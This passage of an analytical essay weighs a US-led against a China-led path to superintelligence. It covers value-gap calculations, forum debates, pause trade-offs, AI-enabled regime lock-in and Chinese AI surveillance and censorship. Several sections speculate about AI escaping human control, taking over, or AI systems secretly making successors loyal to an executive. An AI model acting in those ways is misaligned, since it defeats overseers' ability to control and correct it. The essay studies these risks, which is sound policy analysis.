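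Another commenter pointed out that authoritarian rule by humans requires humans to stay in control of AI. Suppose two people agree that if humans do, there is a 50% chance of permanent authoritarianism. One thinks humans have a 5% chance of keeping control, and so puts the overall chance at 2.5%. The other thinks they have a 90% chance, and gets 45%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat dictatorship as a small risk without being careless. Critics of racing who think humans are reasonably likely to keep control can't do the same, so they need an argument about how bad dictatorship would be.

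An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on that argument. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, China has a 20% chance of developing superintelligence instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

The answer can change if the aim is to do what is best for humanity. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and a world without superintelligence would be as good as a US-led future. Going ahead loses 10 points, while holding back loses 2 points from the chance of a Chinese accident, plus 18 points multiplied by the share of a US-led future's value that a Chinese-led one would lose. The two options are equal when that share is about 44%, so the United States should go ahead only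 if the share is higher.

Carlsmith gives an example with much higher risks, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If China holds back, the United States should rush only if the value gap is above about 89%, assuming that the future after a joint slowdown would be halfway in value between the two countries' futures. But if China is certain to rush, the United States does better to build superintelligence first, however small the value gap, because its own project is less likely to cause extinction.

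## Those who doubt China would be worse, and those who weigh both dangers

Every calculation so far assumes that a US-led future would be better than a China-led one. In the online discussion *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, one participant complained that they had never seen anyone seriously challenge the claim that AGI built by China would mean "an even worse possible world".

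Some people doubt that a China-led transition would be worse. They think the outcome would be about as good whichever country led, or that nobody knows which country's lead would be better. Others accept that a Chinese lead would be worse, but take the danger of losing control of AI just as seriously and try to weigh the two against each other.

### Who would share the wealth

In April 2025 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. The author is neither American nor Chinese and suspects that the idea of a national race is mistaken. But the author assumes, for the sake of argument, that each government could build an AGI that served its national interest, and asks why a foreigner should prefer the American one. The author adds that China's rulers seem more intelligent than America's. One person replied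 that intelligence is a good sign only in someone who cares about you.

The main argument on China's side was about the distribution of wealth. One commenter said that for 50 years the gains from American productivity had gone to the very rich while workers' wages stagnated, and expected AGI to continue the trend until billionaires owned everything and everyone else lived, at best, on a basic income. The commenter thought that China had its capitalists under control and would share the wealth more equally, and that this mattered "at least 100x more" than free speech.

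Joseph Chu made a similar case in a reply to *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*. He argued that because the CCP is "nominally still a communist party", it is more likely to try communism once machines can produce enough for everyone. He admitted that the party might keep the benefits for itself instead.

The Communist Party's name is weak evidence that it would share the wealth from AGI, and its record on redistribution is mixed. Another LessWrong commenter gave Xi credit for his campaigns against inequality and extreme poverty. But Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous public healthcare and pensions that he thinks make people lazy. In a downturn, his government prefers investing in strategic industries to giving households money to spend. The commenter conceded that AGI might make the state rich enough to change this policy.

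The same commenter's better argument for the United States is that it can change course. If AGI took away most people's livelihoods, American voters could elect a government that would redistribute the gains, and they would probably have more than one chance to do so before anything became permanent, while Chinese citizens might have none. This helps only if elections still decide who governs after AGI arrives.

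*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, is less hopeful about American voters. It argues that the best guide to how a country will share future abundance is how it shares what it has now, and expects AI to entrench an American oligarchy. It also says that the Chinese government has been publicising court rulings that stop companies from firing workers because AI can do their jobs. This is some evidence of official concern for workers, though the rulings may matter less than they appear to, as the author concedes, and protecting jobs isn't the same as sharing profits.

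The essay concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse", though its author, a citizen of an American ally, would probably be happier if the United States won. Most of the doubters hold this mild view, and few want China to lead.

### Conduct abroad

Several people in the April discussion pointed out that the United States goes to war and interferes in other countries more often than China does. One of them preferred American values but worried that Americans consider those values right for everybody, and that an AI built on that belief might try to remake the world. This participant thought a Chinese AI might treat Confucian ideas as suited to China and leave other countries alone.

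China's record is hard to interpret because until recently it couldn't send large forces far from home. The United States has come closer to being tested. As another commenter noted, it mostly let other countries run their own affairs even when its nuclear weapons gave it extreme military dominance. This is some reason to trust it with a decisive strategic advantage, though the people who held back in the 1940s won't be deciding next time.

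In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears people may have when they talk about losing to China. China might overthrow Western governments. It might become so rich and prestigious that other countries copied its system, as many have copied America's. Or it might only make its own regime too strong for anyone to overthrow. Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because China isn't an aggressive nation.

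If that is right, the value gap is much smaller than Aschenbrenner's argument implies, since most people outside China would keep their own governments. But his argument doesn't depend on China being aggressive today, and how China behaves as one power among several is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could resist it.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts for a different reason that present conduct is a good guide. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he considers a singularity, in which AI changes the world so much that it is hard to imagine what comes after. He says Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a singularity. This may be true of repression that comes from fear, but rulers also persecute people out of ideology or prejudice, and nothing would stop a ruler with total control from doing so.

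### Limits on power at home

The usual reply to the doubters is that American leaders face limits that Chinese leaders don't. Courts can rule against the president, journalists can expose him and voters can replace him or his party. Americans can also criticise their government in public without going to prison. One commenter added that an American AGI would probably come from a private company whose engineers have their own views about what it should do, while Chinese companies have to listen to party officials.

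Another participant objected to describing China as "just some arbitrary tyranny" and said it has its own checks on power. They argued that the party is supposed to represent the masses, who will force it to change course if its leader becomes an unpopular dictator. They also pointed to factions within the party and to an old Chinese tradition that people may justly revolt against an oppressive ruler. But a robotic army could put down such a revolt. The participant still agreed that American society is friendlier to the individual.

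America's limits on power might not survive either. One commenter argued that a company or president who controlled superintelligence could have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the United States, and that courts and elections would then do little to restrain them. Someone replied that such a plot would need many skilled researchers, all of whom would have to keep it secret. A further reply was that AI systems could do the research themselves and secretly make their successors loyal to the chief executive.

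So the strongest argument for an American lead depends on American institutions outlasting the arrival of AGI. One commenter who distrusted both Trump and Xi said the best argument for America was that someone much more ethical would soon replace Trump. A reply to the June 2026 essay warned against confusing the current American government with the American state.

The doubters would have good reason to trust American institutions more if the presidency changed hands normally in January 2029, with very capable AI already in government use. Their position would look much stronger if a president used AI to get around the courts or an election. They could also change their minds depending on whether Beijing gives households a direct share of the profits from AI, and whether it becomes more aggressive towards its neighbours as its military grows.

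### Values and institutions

Some participants in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* said that Chinese culture itself places less value on individuals or outsiders. Another participant cited a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to test whether Asians reject values such as personal autonomy and free expression. Support for these values was higher in Japan than in the United States or Britain. Once Welzel accounted for education and access to information, the difference between East and West was no longer statistically significant.

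The study is a good answer to anyone who blames Chinese culture, but a poor defence of the CCP, because Chinese citizens may want more freedom than they have and the party doesn't have to give it to them. By the same reasoning, Americans' values would shape an American AGI only if the public had some influence over it.

Wei Dai, replying to *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, said he "may actually slightly prefer" a future under the CCP, though he considers both futures incredibly risky. He thinks the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West. He also worries that free societies might let small groups leave for space with vast computing power and live by whatever rules they liked. A group that believed in hell might then be able to create one.

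David Althaus answered with an online survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Between 16% and 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Althaus's co-author replied that the main results held even when the researchers stopped filtering out careless answers. The survey weakens Wei Dai's reason for preferring China, though it can't settle which country should lead in AI.

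### Weighing both dangers

Many people think that the CCP would be worse and that AI might escape human control, but they don't all reach the same conclusion. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. Racing came out ahead, to niplav's surprise. Alexander agrees that it matters whether the free world gets AI first, but in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* he argues that safety rules would affect the American lead too little to matter, so a person can fear China a great deal and still support them.

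The two-fifths to three-fifths split between takeover risk and a worse future also belongs to this middle position. A LessWrong commenter suggested it, with a "maybe", in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* in October 2025. When asked, the commenter explained that "takeover" meant only takeover by misaligned AI, so a CCP takeover using obedient AI would fall under the other three fifths.

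The estimate gives the shares of the harm but not its size. A participant in the April discussion imagined that the chance of catastrophe was 15% under an American lead and 22% under a Chinese one, a difference of 7 points. If that extra risk is two fifths of the harm, the total is 17.5 points, and the worse future accounts for the other 10.5. Humans would keep control in 78% of China-led futures, so the value gap in those futures would be about 13%. But if the two risks differed by only one point, the same split would give a total of 2.5 points.

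The participant used 15% and 22% only to illustrate that asking which country is safer isn't enough. An all-out race could raise the American risk from 15% to 22%, eliminating the 7-point advantage. Someone who held this view should favour racing less if Chinese developers turned out to be as careful as American ones, and more if they turned out to be reckless.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and its limits

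Carlsmith's March 2026 essay gives the most detailed account of the trade-off. He begins by noting that safety research takes time. If humanity would survive only by slowing down, he argues, a policy of never slowing down amounts to a plan to die. He therefore wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes" now, so that they can slow AI development if the evidence shows they need to.

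Carlsmith then asks how long a pause should last if everyone obeyed it. During a pause, people would die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and a pandemic or nuclear war could happen. He puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Another year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

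The most important factor in this calculation is how quickly the risk falls. If someone will eventually build superintelligence, even a 50% risk is no reason to wait if research can't reduce it. There is good reason to wait, though, if a 5% risk is falling by two percentage points a year.

Real pauses are harder, partly because democracies can lose their lead. An authoritarian country might ignore rules that democracies follow, or use the time to catch up. Even a treaty that limited computer chips might not prevent this, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress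 would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years might hold, but is much less confident about decades.

Another problem is that inspections could reduce the American lead even if both sides obeyed a treaty. An international body might need to know how a new American model works before approving it, and the United States would assume that Chinese inspectors would pass the details home.

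Carlsmith complains that some safety advocates dismiss these harms, either because they don't think permanent dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction or because they doubt anyone could control superintelligence. He doesn't think either view is certain enough to justify ignoring the danger. But he doesn't say how the two dangers compare, so a government can't use his essay to decide how much of its lead to give up.

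He worries more that restraint could concentrate power. If the United States used overwhelming military strength to stop everyone else from building AI, it could end up with the kind of dominance people fear from China. He worries about this even with a coalition of democracies.

Carlsmith would be more favourable to a long pause if there were better ways to check for secret research, or evidence that extra time was making AI much safer. He would be readier to resume development if safety research stalled while unapproved projects caught up. He wants safety standards for each new generation of AI that governments could adjust as their rivals got closer. The leader might then accept more risk of losing control to stay ahead. But if alignment proves hard, he expects that humanity will need some restraint to survive.

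## Whether advanced AI could make a regime permanent

Aschenbrenner's dictator with a robot army is one case of a broader argument about lock-in that applies to any government, including an American or international one. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse an order, lose faith or die. If AI did those people's jobs, and kept doing them the same way, most of what used to end regimes might stop happening.

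The economist Bryan Caplan made a large part of this argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which barely mentions AI. He asked why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes, which tried to remake human behaviour by force, didn't last, and concluded that they could have lasted much longer. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could make a set of institutions permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), summarises their argument and adds to it.

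Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society locked in once its long-run future is much less uncertain than before. By this definition, a regime can be locked in even if its ruler could give up power, as long as the ruler almost certainly never will.

### What has ended dictatorships, and what AI could do about it

A ruler's death rarely ends a dictatorship by itself. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in some other way, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*.

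Caplan nevertheless considers succession the key to how long totalitarianism lasts. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions starved, but their successors wanted something different. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Both regimes would count as survivors in Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study, whose one-year window is too short to capture a slow change of direction. *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) disputes the conventional account of these succession struggles and attributes both men's victories to prestige, manipulation and coercion. If reform didn't win them power, hardliners might have won by the same methods.

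AI could solve the problem of succession by keeping the ruler in place. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them healthy. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how a government could preserve its rules without an immortal ruler. The government writes down the rules and trains an AGI to enforce them. It gives this AGI authority over the military and police, which by then consist mostly of machines, and stores copies of it in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. The AIs that do the daily work will learn and change, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask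 what they meant by the US Constitution. The rules could be liberal or tyrannical, as long as the original AGI understood them and had the goal of enforcing them.

Coups used to be the main danger to dictators. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reports that the military ousted almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% of those who lost it in the decade to 2012. By then, the share who fell to revolts had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Revolts are also more likely than coups to lead to democracy, which followed 45% of revolts and 10% of successful coups.

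Revolts work largely because rulers need other people. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protests threaten a leader directly, when citizens stop complying, and indirectly, when members of the ruling coalition defect. In Beijing in 1989, Deng's authority was "just sufficient to overcome divisions in the military", according to ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* (1991). An army of obedient machines would have no such divisions, and a strike would do little harm to an economy that ran without workers. AI could also do the work of engineers. The historian Stephen Kotkin told the Dwarkesh Podcast that authoritarian states need engineers to compete with other powers but don't want them to have their own ideas about politics.

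Surveillance of the public is probably less important to keeping a regime in power than people assume. Caplan points out that after Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics high up in the party. Cameras in the streets wouldn't find them, but an AI that read everything an official wrote for 30 years might.

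Caplan also doubts that economic failure brought these regimes down, since they were most stable when their economies performed worst. He thinks they ended because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve them. Party elites had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and had lost faith in their own system.

AI might prevent this loss of faith as well. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children. A dictatorship could then create citizens who sincerely supported it, and would not need to spy on them. Rulers might also alter their own minds so they could never doubt their ideology. Such control over minds is much further from present technology than automated police are, and a regime would have to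 survive long enough to develop it.

### Rivals abroad

Removing some of these causes would lengthen a regime's life without making it permanent. Suppose five causes each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime will last about 20 years on average, or about 100 if four of the causes are removed. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it needs a total risk of no more than about 0.07% a year. Whether a regime can become permanent therefore depends mostly on the cause that is hardest to remove, which is probably competition from abroad.

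Nazi Germany is the simplest example of a regime ended by competition with other states. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war, which Caplan thinks he could have avoided with a less aggressive foreign policy. Such mistakes were more likely because people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news. MacAskill expects AI advisers to make fewer errors, but one trained never to contradict the party might be no better at reporting bad news than a frightened official.

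Rivals can also weaken a regime without fighting it. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state faces a dilemma. If it stays open, its future leaders are exposed to the attractions of freer countries. If it closes its borders, it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. A world government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate for centuries without being overtaken. A few totalitarian states could also escape it if they were the only ones left, as in Orwell's *1984*.

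Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that the estimates involved a lot of guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on whether people had other countries to compare with their own.

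This protection is weaker against ordinary authoritarian governments, which Caplan says have been much more durable. Many of them make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so they can allow foreign contact without demoralising their elites. He puts China after Mao in this category. AI would weaken the protection further, since a closed country with AI systems that do good research could produce its own ideas. But it would still have to keep up with its rivals' AI.

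A regime might not have to keep up with its rivals if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could give defenders this advantage indefinitely, especially between star systems, so that whoever held territory at the start could keep it. Countries could also sign treaties and build their military AIs to enforce them, provided each side could check how the other's systems worked.

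Aschenbrenner wants to offer Beijing a guarantee of noninterference. If machines enforced that guarantee, it could protect the CCP's rule at home for as long as the machines lasted, so lock-in inside China is possible whichever country leads. A Chinese lead could extend lock-in to everyone else only if China overcame its rivals or at least dominated them.

### Reasons to doubt it

Even people who worry about lock-in admit that the argument that it could happen is speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, calls his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*.

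In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan himself thought it "highly implausible" that, with modern communications, the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep its monopoly for long enough. MacAskill expects the opposite, because if AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, even a small lead could soon become decisive. The American lead of four to nine months is short enough to suggest that ideas spread quickly, as Caplan expected, but nobody has yet seen how much advantage such a lead gives when progress is much faster.

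Regimes can also change from within, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. MacAskill agrees that a world dictator might reconsider his values or give up power, but thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue with him. A better reason to doubt that AI could make a regime permanent is that an AI enforcing fixed rules forever would also bind the ruler who installs it, and most dictators like to be able to change the rules. If the ruler keeps the power to override the AI, he passes that power to his successor, who may be a reformer.

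Another objection is that nobody can plan for thousands of years, but MacAskill replies that a regime could secure its power in stages. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, and then for 40 more, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk in each period is small. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has about a 35% chance of lasting 10,000 years but will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers would keep getting better at holding power, which no past regime has done for long.

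AI might also help a ruler's opponents plan protests, much as photocopiers and fax machines helped dissidents behind the Iron Curtain. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media has made revolts easier to organise, though it also helps governments track their critics. But organisation alone won't defeat an automated army that always follows orders to shoot. The ruler's own staff may be a more serious danger to him. A coup has always needed only a handful of people, and in an automated army they might be the engineers who control its software. Such a coup could remove the ruler but leave an equally powerful regime in place.

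These objections make permanence less likely but don't rule it out. MacAskill isn't confident that a regime will become permanent. He expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Lock-in needs AI that obeys

Every version of the mechanism depends on the regime's AI doing what its owners want. If it doesn't, the robot police endanger the ruler as well as everyone else. Permanent human dictatorship is therefore most likely in the cases where people can most reliably control AI.

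The value gap formula already allows for part of this, because it multiplies the gap by the chance that humans keep control. But lock-in requires much more reliable control than a country needs to get through the first few years. The AI has to stay loyal through every later upgrade, and its human owners have to be able to tell if it hasn't. Even if AI removes the old causes of regime change, it might become a new one. A 0.1% chance each year that the enforcers stop obeying adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years.

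This matters most for people who expect AI to be moderately controllable. Suppose a careful government can control AI just well enough to avoid disaster at first, but its AI systems gradually drift from their original goals. A Chinese-led future could then be oppressive for decades but not permanently, and the value gap should be smaller than it would be with perfectly obedient AI. Anyone who estimates the gap by imagining a permanent dictatorship is also assuming that someone has solved the control problem very well.

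Losing control of the AI wouldn't necessarily restore freedom. Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might end up at the top of the hierarchy. It would have the same means of keeping power as a human regime, and fewer reasons to keep humans around.

Because of the same dependence, techniques that let people verify an AI's goals reduce the risk of losing control, but are also what a government would need to check on its enforcers for centuries. This is a weak reason to do less safety research, because an AI nobody can control is dangerous under any government, but it does make it more important who can give the AI orders and whether anyone can refuse them.

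### Whether control of AI chips could lead to the same result

Some critics of slowing AI development fear that enforcing a worldwide pause could create a permanent authoritarian order. A body that could stop dangerous AI everywhere would have to control the world's supply of AI chips. Much of the economy would depend on those chips, so the people in charge would have enormous power, and if democracy was already weakening, they might use it to keep their positions permanently.

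Supporters of chip controls often compare them to the controls on uranium. Critics answer that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything, and the critics say there is no known way to find the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else.

Enforcing a pause on AI development would involve inspecting fewer users today than it may later. As Carlsmith notes, frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, so inspectors could start with the largest data centres and leave most users alone. But if the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a job that takes 100,000 chips now will take about 25 in eight years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but if the pause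 lasted for decades, inspectors would still have to check smaller and smaller users.

Caplan worried about this kind of danger long before anyone proposed controls on AI chips. He thought exaggerated fears of doom could persuade countries to unite under a world government, which might then become totalitarian with no free country left outside it. A reader of his summary on Econlib (2005) replied that a world government would at least lack foreign enemies, whom despots often use to justify emergency powers. Caplan accepted, though, that if humanity really were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

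On his figures, replacing today's many countries with a single government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Few policies could reduce the risk of losing control of AI enough to justify that increase, unless the risk was already very high or extinction was much worse than lasting totalitarianism. But an inspection agency would have far less power than a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without coming close to governing any country, partly because it has no army and depends on the states it inspects.

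Carlsmith doubts that a global body with a state's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI. He adds that the pressure to centralise power comes mainly from the need to make everyone slow down. A country that uses part of its own lead to work on safety doesn't need a global enforcer. The fear of a dictatorship based on control of chips is therefore a serious objection to a worldwide ban lasting decades, but a weak one to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for American companies.

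## What a world led by the Chinese Communist Party might be like

People who fear a Chinese lead may have different outcomes in mind. If humans kept control of AI and China came out ahead, it might be the richest of several powers, dominate Asia, or be able to dictate to everyone. The value gap is an average over these outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

An invented example shows how much the worst case matters. Suppose the mildest, middle and worst cases have chances of 70%, 25% and 5%, and would reduce the value of the future by 3%, 10% and 70% compared with a US-led one. The value gap is then about 8%, and more than two-fifths of it comes from the worst case. If the chance of the worst case rises to 30% and that of the mildest falls to 45%, the gap triples to about 25%.

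### China ahead among several powers

In the mildest case, other countries keep their governments, armies and AI, but China is richer and sells much of the technology everyone uses. The way Chinese companies and officials already act abroad gives some idea of this future.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Australian think tank that advises the country's government, calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. A government that buys this technology can use it against its own opponents without taking orders from Beijing. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber) warns that Chinese technology could spread repression in this way.

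Chinese AI models could also spread the Party's censorship. A 2025 national standard sets out how developers should make a generative model politically safe. They must drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must then test the model on questions from 31 categories of risk, from terrorism and obscenity to violating "core socialist values". The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but fewer than 5% of acceptable ones. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

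Ryan and colleagues showed four Chinese models and two American ones 200 images, many of them of subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The Chinese models censored more. They sometimes refused to describe a picture even when an American company hosted the models, so at least some of the censorship was in the models themselves. ChatGPT also moderated its answers, and Google's Gemini was the most open.

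A programmer who uses a Chinese model to write software may never notice any of this. It matters more to a student who uses one to learn history. But as long as several countries make good models, the student can ask one from another country.

A country's economic lead can hurt people abroad even when it has no political aim. Chinese fishing fleets have begun using AI systems that give them a further advantage over local fishermen. Ryan and colleagues found several vessels with these systems in the waters of countries such as Mauritania and Vanuatu, where Chinese boats have often been involved in illegal fishing.

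A richer China could also punish more countries through trade. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine. Australia didn't back down. Its farmers found other buyers for their barley, and China had lifted the duties by 2024. A country with fewer alternatives might have given in.

Beijing's proposals for governing AI also fit this case best. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respect for national sovereignty, an equal right for all countries to develop AI, and discussions at the United Nations. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In AI+, its plan for spreading AI through its own economy, China also promises accessible tools for poorer countries. Ryan and colleagues see this as a way to embed Chinese standards in other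 countries' systems.

China's emphasis on sovereignty would leave each government free to use AI on its own people as it liked. That would help dictators stay in power, but it isn't a plan to govern the world from Beijing. However, China has good reason to defend sovereignty while it isn't dominant, and might lose interest in it if it became dominant.

### China dominant in Asia

If China dominated Asia, its neighbours would have to defer to it on defence and foreign policy, and Taiwan's 23 million people would probably lose their self-government.

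Hong Kong shows what can happen to a free society once the Party can override its institutions. Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, after the mass protests, and most of the city's opposition parties and independent newspapers have since closed. In November 2026, the police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network, which they say also serves to protect national security. The police have promised that officers will review whatever the system flags and keep personal data for no more than six months, according to Zhao (2026), *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, in the state newspaper Global Times. The city also plans an AI-powered "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

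Police in many democracies use similar cameras, but in Hong Kong political speech can be a national security offence, and few independent institutions are left to object.

Hong Kong is a good guide to Taiwan's prospects, because the Party considers both to be Chinese territory. It is a worse guide for Japan or Vietnam, which might fare more like Finland did in the Cold War. Finland stayed democratic but took care not to offend the Soviet Union.

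Exiles and critics in the region would be in more danger than most of their neighbours. Under its new Ethnic Unity Law, China claims authority over anyone in the world who undermines ethnic unity, including non-citizens. Ryan and colleagues report that the state wants to monitor minority languages in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. Human Rights in China notes that in September, Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that was misusing its Claude models. Exiles and critics can now find safety in countries willing to refuse Beijing's requests, but there would be fewer such countries if China dominated Asia.

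### China able to dictate to the world

No country has ever been able to dictate to all the others, so the best available evidence of how the Party would use that power is how it treats people who can't refuse it now. Nearly all of them live in China.

The Chinese Communist Party's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang is the strongest reason to fear a world it leads. By widely cited estimates, the state detained about a million of them from 2017. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

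The pressure on minorities has continued in other forms. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) explains that the law, which took effect in July, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Only AI could realistically enforce such a law on the scale it requires. The state is developing systems to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and it funds this work itself because companies see little profit in such small languages. But the technology still has large gaps. Models that Lopez and Ottinger tested wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked.

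AI is also spreading through ordinary policing. *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) reports that during 2025, institutions across China proposed systems that would combine street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports to predict trouble. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes cameras shown at a police equipment fair in Beijing, which companies said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Claims about reading motives deserve little trust, but a bad prediction can still put someone in prison. Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences, which Ryan and colleagues think could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

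AI can find and delete banned material online within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still rely on people for cultural and political judgement. Engineers have compared the work to a game of Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing new ways to refer to forbidden subjects.

The Party's system of control is therefore very wide but uneven. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the RAND think tank by Mei and Jake Rinaldi (2026), describes AI as a "workaround" for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi has never unified, but warns that AI may also create new vulnerabilities. Superintelligence could probably fix many of these weaknesses, so they offer little comfort about a world in which only China had it.

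### Does AI repression work?

A government can buy a lot of surveillance technology without becoming safer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition had reduced unrest in China. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news events. They then searched about three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, and compared unrest with police purchases in each prefecture, a unit of local government, for each quarter.

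An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police can't control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, particularly when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. If facial recognition works, such weather should cause less unrest in places where police already have a lot of the technology.

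An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by about half where police had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to some places having more modern local governments.

These results are good evidence that AI helps the police, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Allowing for statistical error, the one-quarter reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Police chose their earlier purchases, even though they couldn't control the weather, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The study also measures local unrest rather than threats to the regime, and its data end before large language models arrived. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability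 doesn't yet depend mainly on AI.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Such a contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export, although the researchers found only 176 export deals in all. In this industry, at least, the demand for political control funded innovation, which counts against the common view that dictatorships are bad at innovation and will eventually fall behind.

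### A comfortable future that stops improving

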